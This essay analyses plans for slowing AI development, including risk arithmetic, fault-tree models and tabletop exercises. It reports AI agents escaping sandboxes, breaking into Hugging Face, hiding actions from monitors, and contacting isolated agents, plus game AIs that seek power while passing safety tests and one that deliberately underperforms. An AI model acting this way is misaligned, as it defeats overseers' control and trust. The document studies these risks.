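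The two plans could also overlap. The AI Futures Project's favorite version of Plan S pauses AI progress for several years while the world works out how to continue safely, which makes it roughly Plan A with a longer pause at the start. Some readers would use the pause to raise human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide how to proceed. A member of the team replied that enhancing most of the population would almost certainly take more than 30 years.

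### Would the two governments keep the deal?

Alexander thinks China has good reasons to sign a treaty: it shares American worries about losing control and about social upheaval, and an enforced tie is better than a race it is losing. The second reason depends on the United States still having a clear lead in 2029. hardlyworking1 adds that a treaty would be harder to reach if that lead disappeared.

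Critics of any such deal point out that the United States would be giving up an advantage. Kokotajlo replies that restraint is more attractive to the leading country with AI than with nuclear weapons. A country's warheads are very unlikely to go off by accident, but its AI systems might well turn on it. A president could also use superintelligence to become a dictator, which would be hard to do with a nuclear arsenal. These are good reasons for the leading country to slow down, provided its government believes in the danger.

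In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that mutually assured compute destruction would be less stable than nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence is fairly stable because enough weapons would survive a first strike to retaliate, but the datacenters in Canada and Mongolia would be extremely valuable and deliberately easy to seize. In a crisis or a false alarm, each side might act first for fear of losing everything. Friedman also objects that the plan treats the host countries as convenient locations, when they have governments and interests of their own.

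*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* asks what happens when one country thinks the other is doing something unsafe. Under the plan, the countries can discuss the problem and, if that fails, destroy each other's most valuable investments, with no procedure in between. Kokotajlo compares the agreement to the US-Soviet alliance in the Second World War. Hundreds of officials on each side would be in constant contact and settle problems as they arose, even though neither side trusted the other. The critics have the better case here, because constant contact would help with misunderstandings but doesn't determine who prevails in a real disagreement. Arms control agreements usually include some process for handling alleged violations, and a future version of the plan could add one.

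Monitoring also can't force anyone to act on the results. A comment in *AI 2040 Plan A thread* points out that even when evidence appears, "the people in charge can still explain it away". OpenBrain's leaders do this in the race ending of *AI 2027*. Publishing the research would at least let outsiders see the same evidence.

Tom Davidson, who also commented on *AI 2027*, worries that Plan A's new datacenters would make any later race much faster. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, accepts that building them is a good idea only if covert projects are a serious threat, monitoring is reliable, and each side would destroy its chips if the deal failed. If Friedman is right about the last condition, governments should build far fewer datacenters. A contributor to the scenario prefers a similar approach, with tight limits on the supply of chips and less effort to hold back algorithms, and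 thinks it could gain 15–30 years in many cases.

### Research that inspectors can't see

Even if both governments mostly comply, either could hide some chips. Investigators might miss 1.5% of them, which would be enough for a secret project. Alexander reports that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. This is one reason the plan doesn't just wait 50 years.

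In *Plan A*, a secret project would need over ten years to do what companies were about to do in one or two, because it would have only about a thirtieth of the computing power the leading companies had before the deal. It would also struggle to use the monitored expert-level systems for its research without someone noticing. The team's best guess is a 10% chance that a covert project reaches expert-level AI undetected before 2040, and about a 50% chance that the deal collapses or badly weakens by then. The first figure is shaky because, according to *Additional research for Plan A*, many members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and they remain very uncertain.

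A breakthrough that made large datacenters unnecessary would be worse. Chips and algorithms improve every year, so a system that needs a city-sized datacenter today might eventually run on a university's computers. Alexander says agreements that don't rely on trust would then be impossible, because anyone could hide a few machines.

A reader of the announcement argues that Plan A makes this more likely by requiring researchers to publish their ideas. Most major advances in AI spread because their inventors shared them freely, including the *transformer*, the design behind today's language models. The reader would restrict advanced knowledge to researchers with security clearances and make sharing it outside that group a serious crime.

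The AI Futures Project replies that such restrictions would have some benefits but make it harder for the public to judge whether AI systems are safe. The project is open to them if there is political will for them. The plan already tries to slow algorithmic research, and companies have less reason to look for new methods when they can't keep them to themselves. A second reader pointed out another problem with secrecy. If only the American and Chinese governments knew of an extremely efficient method, each could run it secretly, and neither could check on the other.

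The disagreement is about whether powerful AI will keep needing a lot of hardware. One reader who favors Plan A estimates that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power. If so, inspectors can control most of that progress, but a single advance that needs little computing power could be enough to get around them. Plan A's transparency is also hard to reverse, because a government that changes its mind can't make people forget what they have read.

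### Who would control the companies?

Plan A keeps AI companies privately owned under strict rules. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement finds this unlikely because, by 2028, AI companies could be rich, powerful and widely disliked, and candidates would be competing to offer voters dramatic solutions. A government takeover would be easier to explain than a transparency treaty with China. Earlier nationalizations and the Defense Production Act, which the President uses in *AI 2027*, provide precedents. The reader also doubts that any government that believed in superintelligence would leave it to private firms.

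A government takeover of American AI developers wouldn't necessarily end the agreement, since inspectors could monitor the same datacenters whoever owned them. But it would undermine the aim of spreading AI across many independent companies, and would leave the government regulating itself. Transparency would then matter even more, but a government that controlled every American developer would be well placed to end it.

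The companies might also prevent the plan from starting. "AI 2040: Plan A" predicts that the leading developers will strongly oppose it and will persuade themselves that the best course for humanity is one that lets them keep accumulating power. hardlyworking1 notes that the scenario doesn't pursue this problem, because it assumes the American government makes the right choice anyway.

### What waiting would cost

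If superintelligence would have turned out well in 2030, Plan A delays its benefits by ten years, and people would die in the meantime of diseases that superintelligence could have cured. Alexander replies that the slow path would still be faster than almost anyone expects. Expert-level systems could cure cancer by 2035. Kokotajlo thinks that even if all AI progress stopped today, people would spend the next 20 years finding uses for existing models, with effects comparable to those of the internet.

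These answers assume that AI is about to become enormously powerful. If it instead turns out to be a normal technology, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, the controls and the delay would serve no purpose, and Alexander concedes that he would be "wrong about everything".

Delay also has other risks, because a longer wait leaves more time for a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that aligned AI might have prevented. Alexander expects the danger from AI to fall as alignment research advances, while these other dangers accumulate. At some point, which he guesses is decades away, further delay would do more harm than good.

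Ending the slowdown safely may be harder than starting it. Humans have to decide whether the AI systems are aligned when those systems have done most of the research, much as OpenBrain does with Safer-4 in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. *Plan A* describes the main danger as a harmful design that gets past every safeguard. Its decision-makers are better protected than OpenBrain because they have years to look for faults, published research, and rival systems to check one another's work, but a mistake would be just as final. One reader doubts that humans would still have a choice by then, after years alongside millions of AI systems as capable as they are. hardlyworking1 adds that the plan gives companies too little incentive to do safety research, although it depends on that research succeeding.

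### What would have to be ready by 2029

The president can choose Plan A only if other people have done much of the work beforehand. Engineers need to build and test the monitoring devices, including kits that limit existing datacenters to serving customers. Kokotajlo also wants governments to track chips, protect whistleblowers and hire people who understand AI. Another proposal is to limit how much of their computing power companies use for research, for example by requiring them to use 80% of it to serve customers. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has no such limit, and the committee votes without a monitoring system to offer China.

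Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about the order, and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Chinese developers make much of their progress by building on American work, so slowing the United States would slow China too. Washington could therefore begin before it had an agreement, though a government afraid of losing its lead might refuse to move first.

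The schedule may still be too slow. Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, so by his estimate there is about an even chance that AI systems will already be doing the research when the winner of that year's election takes office in January 2029. If they are, the new president would face a decision much more like the committee's vote in *AI 2027*.

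## How much do risk estimates change with the choice made?

Kokotajlo's estimate of a 15% chance of total catastrophe under Plan A has to be compared with the risk without the plan to show how much the plan would help. The plan's effect on overall risk also depends on how likely governments are to adopt it. If the only options are slowing down and racing, overall risk is $P(\text{slow}) \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{slow}) + P(\text{race}) \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{race})$.

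Suppose a forecaster gives a slowdown a 30% chance, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% with a slowdown and 70% with a race. Her overall risk estimate is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58. If a campaign then raised the chance of a slowdown by 10 points, to 40%, her estimate would fall by 4 points, to 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.54.

The total risk changes by the change in P(slow) multiplied by the gap between the two risks, here 0.1 × 0.4, or 4 percentage points. Even if a slowdown were certain, this forecaster would still estimate the risk at 30%.

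Making a race safer also lowers the total risk. If researchers cut the risk of catastrophe in a race from 70% to 60%, the forecaster's total would fall by seven points, because she expects a race 70% of the time. A ten-point cut to the risk in a slowdown would lower it by only three points. So she could think slowing down is much the better choice and still work on making a race less dangerous, if that is easier than making a slowdown more likely.

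### What the published estimates say

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five plans, ordered from most to least political will required. Plan A needs strong international cooperation and allows ten years for safety work. Under Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. Under Plan C, the leading company uses its lead of two to nine months to reduce misalignment, then quickly hands the work over to AI systems. Under Plan D, a small team inside a company works with limited computing power and almost no institutional support. Under Plan E, hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort, so the priority is to build political will.

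Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Even so, he concludes that people should work mainly on Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. This makes sense if international cooperation is unlikely, for the same reason the forecaster above might work on making a race safer.

*AI 2040* reuses these letters for somewhat different plans. Its Plan D, for example, is the race, with at least 1% of resources going to safety. Eli Lifland compared the plans in a supplement, which *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarizes. The supplement separates Plan C, in which the leading company slows down by itself for at least a month, from "C+", in which domestic regulation slows American companies by at least two months.

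| Plan in *AI 2040* | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Risk of misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance of the plan happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | About 6 years | 28% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage of China | About 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 55% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company spends its lead | About 1.1 years | 60% | 20% | 10–20% |
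| D: race | About 1 year | 75% | 10% | 25–50% |

The last column gives the range across five authors. The other figures are Lifland's own medians, assuming someone attempts each plan from early 2029. He gives no comparable figures for Plan S, the indefinite shutdown.

Plan A does better largely because it provides far more safety work. Lifland expects about a million researcher-years of it under Plan A and 200 under Plan D. The expected gap in computing power for safety is even larger, equivalent to running one H100, a common AI chip, for 100 billion years under Plan A and 500,000 years under Plan D.

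With these figures, the formula covers five options instead of two. Using the midpoint of each range in the last column, scaled so the midpoints add up to 100%, gives a total takeover risk of about 61%. Moving ten points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would lower the total by 4.7 points, while moving them to Plan C would lower it by 1.5. Cutting the risk under Plan D by ten points would lower the total by about 4.2 points, nearly as much as the move to Plan A. The calculation is rough because it combines one author's risk estimates with a group's odds and leaves out plans that aren't in the table.

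The table also shows that avoiding takeover doesn't ensure a great future. Under Plan A, Lifland estimates a 72% chance of avoiding takeover but only a 42% chance of a great future. If a great future requires avoiding misaligned takeover, the chance of reaching one after avoiding takeover is 42 ÷ 72, or about 58%. Under Plan D it is 10 ÷ 25, or 40%. Plan A therefore has better odds than Plan D at both steps, but even if people avoid takeover under Plan A, there is still roughly a two-in-five chance of a disappointing future. Permanent rule by a small group, which could happen in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, would presumably be one such future.

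### How far the estimates can be trusted

All these numbers are individual judgments, because there are no earlier transitions to superintelligence from which to calculate a rate. Lifland says he is not at all confident in his precise figures, but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. Hamamoto's article is also a secondhand account, which a consulting company produced with the help of AI.

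The estimates also do not come from independent groups. The AI Futures Project credits *AI 2040* to six people, including Greenblatt, Lifland and Kokotajlo. The three have read the same research and discussed one another's arguments, so their agreement that Plan A is safest is weaker evidence than it would be if three separate teams had reached it.

Kokotajlo and Greenblatt would both choose Plan A, but they disagree about how much it would reduce the risk of takeover. Under Plan D, Kokotajlo puts the chance of avoiding takeover at 10% and Greenblatt puts it at 55%. Under Plan A, all the individual estimates fall between 70% and 81%. Compared with a race, Plan A therefore lowers takeover risk by 60 to 71 percentage points for Kokotajlo and 15 to 26 points for Greenblatt. Kokotajlo should be willing to give up much more for it.

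They also disagree widely about Plan C. Larsen and Kokotajlo put its takeover risk at about 70%, Lifland and Dean at about half, Brendan Halstead at about a third and Greenblatt at about 20%. By Greenblatt's estimates, a company that used its lead to work on safety would cut the takeover risk from a race by more than half, while by Kokotajlo's it would cut that risk by less than a quarter, and only a much longer slowdown would make survival likely.

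Some of the published estimates are hard to reconcile. 80,000 Hours reports that Kokotajlo compares his 15% for Plan A to playing Russian roulette with everyone. But the lowest individual estimate of takeover risk in the supplement is 19%, and a total that includes takeover can't be lower than takeover alone. Greenblatt's 7% from 2025 is lower still. Differences in definition may explain this. A takeover that leaves most people alive might not count as total catastrophe, and Lifland's estimates cover a range of ways of carrying out each plan, including bad ones. The forecasters may also have given different answers at different times.

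Estimates of the chance that anyone adopts Plan A vary too. The supplement gives 3–15%, while the team gives 5–20% elsewhere. Kokotajlo has already changed his own estimate, and he discusses why with Lawfare. At these odds, nearly all the overall risk comes from the other plans. If there is a 10% chance that governments adopt Plan A, and a 15% chance of catastrophe if they do, Plan A accounts for 1.5 percentage points of the overall risk.

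### Why a gap in risk is not always an effect

Lifland's figures for Plans A and D differ by 47 percentage points, but a gap between two conditional probabilities doesn't establish that choosing Plan A would reduce risk by that much.

Suppose there are 100 possible worlds. Alignment is easy in half of them, where the risk of catastrophe is 20%, and hard in the other half, where the risk is 80%. Slowing down doesn't change the risk in any of these worlds. But leaders slow down in 80% of the easy worlds and only 20% of the hard ones, perhaps because safety work is cheap where alignment is easy, so a pause costs companies little.

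| | Leaders slow down | Leaders race |
|---|---|---|
| Easy worlds | 40 worlds, 8 catastrophes | 10 worlds, 2 catastrophes |
| Hard worlds | 10 worlds, 8 catastrophes | 40 worlds, 32 catastrophes |
| All worlds | 50 worlds, 16 catastrophes (32%) | 50 worlds, 34 catastrophes (68%) |

Across all 100 worlds, the risk is 32% with a slowdown and 68% without one. The gap is 36 points, but slowing down has no effect on the risk. If a campaign persuaded every leader to slow down, catastrophe would still happen in 50 of the 100 worlds.

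The formula for total risk is still correct here, since 0.5 × 0.32 + 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.5. It becomes misleading when someone raises P(slow) and assumes the two conditional risks stay the same. If leaders in hard worlds begin to slow down, the average world with a slowdown becomes more dangerous.

To find the effect, an analyst has to compare slowing down with racing in the same kind of world, then average over the kinds. Writing $w$ for the kind of world and $C$ for catastrophe, the reduction in risk from slowing down is

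$$\sum_w P(w)\,\big[P(C \mid \text{race}, w) - P(C \mid \text{slow}, w)\big]$$

Here that is 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.2) + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.8) = 0.

The error can also go the other way. Hard worlds might have more frightening accidents, which would make leaders there more likely to slow down. Suppose they slow down in 80% of hard worlds and 20% of easy ones, and that slowing down cuts the risk from 80% to 70% in hard worlds and from 20% to 10% in easy ones. The observed risk would be 58% with a slowdown and 32% without one. Slowing down would lower the risk in every world but appear to raise it, just as seeing a doctor can appear to make people sick because sick people are more likely to go.

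Government competence is probably another hidden factor, alongside alignment difficulty. A government that can negotiate with China and run inspections is likely to be competent in other ways, for instance at stopping a terrorist from using AI to build a biological weapon. If Plan A happens only in worlds with competent governments, some of the safety in those worlds comes from the governments themselves, and a less capable government that copied the plan would gain less safety from it.

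Lifland avoids part of this problem by assuming that someone attempts each plan from the same date. This brings his estimates closer to measuring what a choice would do, rather than what the world would be like if leaders happened to make it. He still has to imagine which government makes the attempt and how well it performs, so forecasters who imagine different governments will give different numbers for the same plan.

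*AI 2027* avoids the problem by giving both endings the same beginning, but it covers only one kind of world. The vote's effect in that story could differ greatly from its average effect across all the worlds the authors consider possible.

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* argues that a global moratorium could have advantages even if alignment is fairly easy, because it would also reduce misuse, social instability and conflict between states. A forecaster who counts only AI takeover would miss those benefits. The paper also finds that countries could move from cooperative development to a moratorium by gradually tightening controls, whereas a country that starts by seeking an advantage over its rivals would find it much harder to cooperate later. The formula treats the decision as happening once, so it omits the part of an early choice's value that comes from keeping better choices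 available later.

It will be hard to tell afterwards whose forecasts were right. If governments race, the forecasts about Plan A will go untested, and vice versa. Even for the path governments take, a single outcome is compatible with almost any estimate, because survival would be unsurprising whether the risk had been 15% or 50%.

### Separating choices from facts

An analyst can reduce the confusion by writing down which parts of a catastrophe depend on decisions and which don't. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, do this with a *fault tree*, a diagram that engineers use to work out how a nuclear power plant could fail. The catastrophe is at the top, and the branches below it show which combinations of events would cause it. Their tree starts from a "seed AI", a system able to improve itself repeatedly until it becomes superintelligent.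 Six conditions must all hold:

- It is possible for such a system to reach superintelligence.
- Someone builds one.
- Containment fails, so the system gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world.
- Human attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- It doesn't develop safe goals by itself.
- Nothing deters it from using its power to cause a catastrophe.

A catastrophe of this kind requires all six conditions to hold, so its probability is the product of six probabilities, each conditional on the earlier conditions holding. Barrett and Baum assign no numbers because they consider the quantities too uncertain. For illustration, if each probability were 80%, the probability of catastrophe would be about 26%. If governments halved the chance that anyone builds a seed AI, and the other five probabilities stayed the same, the total would also halve, to about 13%.

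Decisions can affect three of the six conditions in the tree. Review boards could make it less likely that someone builds a seed AI by stopping or defunding risky projects, and could require the remaining projects to use containment. Developers could confine a system, for example by cutting it off from the outside world, or use other AI systems to hold it back. Funders could encourage research into safe goals. Barrett and Baum also consider enhancing human abilities so that people could keep up with a system that improves slowly. Their diagram has no intervention for the other three conditions, one of which, whether superintelligence is possible at all, doesn't depend on anyone's decisions.

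A single decision can affect several conditions, sometimes in opposite directions. Barrett and Baum point out that if developers build a seed AI earlier, it may improve more slowly and be easier to contain, because the available hardware is weaker. But researchers will have had less time to work out how to give it safe goals. If a delay raises the chance that containment fails from 60% to 75%, and lowers the chance that goal-setting fails from 80% to 50%, the product of the two falls from 0.48 to 0.375. Delay still helps, but someone who looked only at the goals would overestimate the benefit.

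The structure of the tree is uncertain too. Some safety measures go into a system before it starts improving itself, and others take place while it improves. Barrett and Baum don't know whether one set would be enough or whether both have to work, so they draw a gate labelled "AND/OR?". Two analysts who agree on every individual probability could therefore reach very different estimates of the overall risk. For example, each set might have an independent 30% chance of failing. If catastrophe requires both to fail, its probability is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If either failure is enough, it is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%.

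### Counting the ways to survive

A second model starts from survival. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways in which humanity could avoid destruction by AI:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
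- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that has such a goal.

They compare these four layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where disaster requires a path through the holes in all four. To calculate the risk, a forecaster estimates each layer's chance of failing if the earlier ones have failed, then multiplies these chances. If they were 90%, 80%, 60% and 70%, the risk would be about 30%.

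Cappelen and colleagues argue that dismissing the risk requires unreasonable confidence in these layers. To bring the risk down to 1% with four equally good layers, each would need about a 68% chance of working. The last layer would need that reliability even after the science had gone smoothly, no ban had held, and the most powerful systems had developed dangerous goals.

Only the cultural plateau is itself a collective decision, but decisions also affect alignment and oversight. A technical plateau requires very little action from anyone. According to Cappelen and colleagues, someone who puts most hope in a ban should prepare to use AI accidents to win support for one. Someone who trusts in alignment should look for conditions under which AI systems would be content to coexist with people. Someone who puts most hope in oversight should work to prevent accidents and monitor systems that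 might be misaligned.

These strategies can conflict. Cappelen and colleagues expect powerful systems to have goals that clash with human ones, partly because resources are scarce and partly because humans plan to control the systems. Stricter oversight might therefore make alignment harder. A race could also weaken both alignment and oversight, by leaving less time for research and making people less willing to switch off a suspect system. Forecasters who treat safeguards as independent will underestimate the risk when one cause can defeat several of them.

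Plan A ends with superintelligence, so it doesn't count as a cultural plateau. It would reduce risk through the later layers, alignment and oversight. In the invented example, suppose a long slowdown raised the chance that alignment works from 40% to 60%, and the chance that oversight works from 30% to 50%. The risk would fall from about 30% to 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5, or about 14%, with no change in the odds of a ban.

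These totals aren't directly comparable with those for *AI 2040*. Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years. They count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but not worlds where AI systems hold political power and leave people free in their private lives. Lifland would presumably count some of those worlds as misaligned takeovers. Barrett and Baum also assume, for the sake of argument, that losing control to a superintelligence isn't a catastrophe in itself.

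The long period makes the cultural plateau especially hard to achieve, because a ban would have to last the whole time. Governments might keep today's systems and forbid anything stronger, but Cappelen and colleagues think that line would be hard to draw. Stricter bans would outlaw machine learning altogether, or even programming languages. Any of these bans would need people to agree that AI threatens their survival, and then to hold back even though each country and company could gain by continuing.

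## How likely are developers and governments to slow down?

To slow down, developers and governments have to give up something they want because of a danger they can't be sure of. Nobody has yet faced this choice with a superintelligence, so the evidence comes from games in which players act it out and from smaller decisions that companies and governments made in 2026.

### What players do in tabletop exercises

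In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI in one of the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises. Each 30-minute round covers a few months, and his character becomes more capable every round, including at training its own successors. Adler starts by rolling dice, and in at least one version of the game, the AI player randomly draws the system's goals, which can include aligned goals, misaligned goals or a mixture of the two.

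Two of the group's games differed mainly in which government wanted a pause. In the first, the American government was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the players expected the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, called "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the worried and competent one, and the AI systems won easily. In that game, the AI companies, the safety community and Europe behaved roughly as the players thought they really would.

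Bargaining power explains much of the difference. If the United States proposes a pause, it can fall back on winning the race and accepting some risk of AI takeover, so China will take almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. In the first game, China couldn't even persuade economic partners such as Brazil, which were afraid to oppose the United States, to support its counterproposal. In "Optimal China", China had nothing to offer a leading country that didn't care about the risk. That game also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time for diplomacy. Kokotajlo thought the Chinese side could have pushed harder for a deal early on, and wants to see someone try.

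These two games support Plan A's assumption that the US government has to want the agreement. They can't show whether it would want the agreement, because the organizers made that a premise of the first game.

The "Optimal China" game also raises doubts about whether leaders would get a clear warning. The American companies' safety tests missed the AI system's misalignment because they mostly checked for flagrant misbehavior, and this system sought power while keeping to some ethical limits. Leaders on all sides needed AI advisers to keep up, and the AI systems used every human quarrel to advance their own goals. They could even influence the people who wrote their rules. One player doubted that real systems would be so persuasive, but a leader who relies on such an adviser might never see a reason to slow down.

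In another exercise, the Western AI system was aligned, but none of the other players knew it. Whenever the Western players tried to get more out of it, it announced that it was deliberately underperforming, which horrified them and led them to assume it was misaligned. After the game, the AI player explained that it had been trying to give the world a smooth transition. In yet another exercise, every AI system was misaligned, and the people playing them declined to build superintelligences because they doubted they could control the results. So a slowdown can also come from AI systems, which have the same reason to be careful as human developers.

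*Intelligence Rising*, a separate game about the future of AI, has a longer record, with 43 games run over four years and almost 200 hours of play. Its facilitators found that players tried to accumulate researchers, computing power and data, which drive AI progress. American technology companies and American leaders often clashed over autonomous weapons, but they settled these disputes through agreements over policy or resources. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI without stopping it, and made the world less stable. These are the facilitators' impressions of what tends to happen, so they don't show how often players choose to slow down.

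RAND, an American research organization, has designed exercises closer to the committee in *AI 2027*. Players act as members of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the President on security. They face an acute crisis caused by advanced AI, discuss options from their staffs, and recommend a course of action. RAND has reported on four runs of one scenario, enough to show arguments that officials might use but far too few to estimate how often a real committee would choose restraint.

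### Why a player's choice is weak evidence about a leader's

The game should make restraint look easier than it is, because players lose nothing in real life by voting to pause, whereas a chief executive who pauses may lose customers, staff and investors, and a president may lose an election. But players can also be more reckless than leaders, since nobody really dies if they start a war. In "Optimal China", for example, non-nuclear missile strikes on datacenters destroyed much of the world's computing power. It isn't clear which bias is larger.

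The person playing the AI is also no smarter than the other players. Adler points out that a real superintelligence would probably have better plans than any of his. Players may therefore find it easier than real leaders would to contain the system or spot its lies.

The organizers' choices also matter. They decide when the game starts, how much computing power each side has, and how worried each government is. In the "Optimal China" game, one company's AI systems made up about 20% of the world's AI population at first and a little over 50% at one point, so a few people's decisions had a large effect. A struggle at an American company then depended on who physically controlled the computers and wrote its AI systems' instructions, which suggests that a vote to stop would have little effect if the voters didn't control the computers.

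The games are better for finding moves that a scenario's writers missed than for estimating how likely each move is. Real decisions are more useful for estimating likelihood, though their stakes have so far been much lower.

### OpenAI stops twice

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

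Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (18 August 2026) that OpenAI had paused frontier training and shifted resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The company's own account, *Path to Astra* (September 2026), describes a narrower pause of two weeks in the reinforcement learning that prepares the latest models for release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

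The second pause began on 20 September, when OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company used the time to strengthen its defenses, then had teams of AI agents try to break out. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from.

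One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Its developers had fixed the error in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but hadn't released a new version. An AI company's containment therefore depends partly on outsiders who may not know the company relies on them.

OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after pausing it. It says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. That is reassuring about the easiest attacks, but it doesn't show what a more capable model could do with more effort.

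In both cases OpenAI made the decision itself and had strong evidence. Its agents had broken into another company, and a model had reached the internet when it wasn't supposed to. OpenBrain's committee, by contrast, has only circumstantial evidence when it votes on Agent-4. OpenAI's pauses are therefore better evidence of how a company responds to an obvious breach than of how it would respond to a system that schemes quietly and leaves ambiguous signs.

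OpenAI also chose when each pause ended. It announced on 23 October that it had restarted training three weeks earlier. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, had published the results of a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. As The Straits Times reports, they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

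The delay in announcing the restart would matter a great deal in an agreement between rivals, though not much if the only question were whether one company had fixed its security. A competitor that stopped training because OpenAI had stopped could have waited three weeks without knowing that OpenAI was training again. This is why Plan A requires companies to publish their training logs.

### How costly the pauses were

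The two general pauses lasted about 25 days in total, though the largest run may have been delayed longer than the others. In the AI Futures Project's comparison of plans, even Plan C, in which the leading company uses its own lead for safety work, assumes a slowdown of at least a month. OpenAI's second pause would have used less than a fifth of the two-month lead that OpenBrain has when its committee votes.

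A pause of the same length would sacrifice more progress if AI were doing the research. Agent-4 makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so an 11-day pause would give up progress that would ordinarily take more than a year and a half. The reasons to stop would also be stronger by then, but a company's willingness to lose 11 days in 2026 is poor evidence that it would do so again when research is moving that fast.

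OpenAI's response during the September pause also differs from the slowdown ending. In that ending, OpenBrain shuts down the suspect system and builds a more transparent one. The repairs OpenAI described were mostly to the environment around its models: software patches, network restrictions, monitoring and ways to shut systems down. They resemble the compromise OpenBrain's chief executive proposes, which improves monitoring while research continues at nearly full speed. These repairs may have been a sensible response to models that had exploited weak defenses, but they would do much less about a model whose goals were the problem.

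OpenAI also shelved its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Shelving a release is different from pausing training. The company gives up revenue, but it may not slow AI development at all, because it can keep using the model for its own research, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2.

### Did competitors follow?

Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, also paused some of its work in the summer of 2026, although it had removed a pledge to pause from its safety policy that February. This suggests that a company can pause briefly when something goes wrong even without a written pledge. It also suggests that a pledge doesn't guarantee a longer pause, because the company can drop it before the situation it was meant for arises.

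Other laboratories had their own reasons to be careful. *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, an article in the Brazilian news magazine Veja, describes how OpenAI's agents had intruded on an Australian government portal and several American government sites, and mentions similar reports about other laboratories. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Several companies may therefore have independently become more cautious at around the same time. This matters for forecasts because companies that react to their own accidents may all stop reacting once the accidents become less visible.

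AI company employees called for a more coordinated approach in a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, as did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Public support from the head of a leading company makes a joint slowdown easier to propose, because rivals know that someone else would consider it. But each company would still gain by continuing while the others held back.

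AI companies and the White House also reached a voluntary accord on AI safety. Such an accord can help companies that already want to be careful by giving them a common standard, but it does little to restrain a company that thinks it is about to win, as OpenBrain's leaders do when they ask the President why they should stop.

### The case against slowing down

President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that his government would oppose "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". "SI" stands for "superintelligence", the term he prefers for AI in general. He had already refused to put "brakes" on the technology before the speech. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that he also said the United States leads in AI, called it the greatest technological transformation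 since the Industrial Revolution, and said it was already bringing extraordinary prosperity to people around the world.

Trump called AI almost completely good, with some bad elements that people have to manage carefully. He argues that governments should deal with those elements without holding back the whole technology. On this view, a general slowdown would do large and certain harm to everyone to prevent problems that narrower measures could address.

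OpenAI's September pause gives this argument some support. The company found specific flaws, fixed them and resumed training within two weeks. If most of the danger comes from faults like these, repairing them as they appear would be much less disruptive than a slowdown lasting years. The argument is weaker if the danger comes from systems that behave well until they are powerful enough to resist correction, because nobody could count on an accident to reveal what needed repair.

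International competition provides another argument against slowing down. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that, before the Shenzhen summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China should have no illusions about their differences over AI. Someone who expects China to use any American pause to catch up can accept every warning about misalignment and still oppose a pause by the United States alone. Much the same argument decides the vote in the race ending. But it applies much less to an agreement that both countries can verify.

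Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). At least one senior American official therefore knows the argument for slowing down, but the government has not adopted it.

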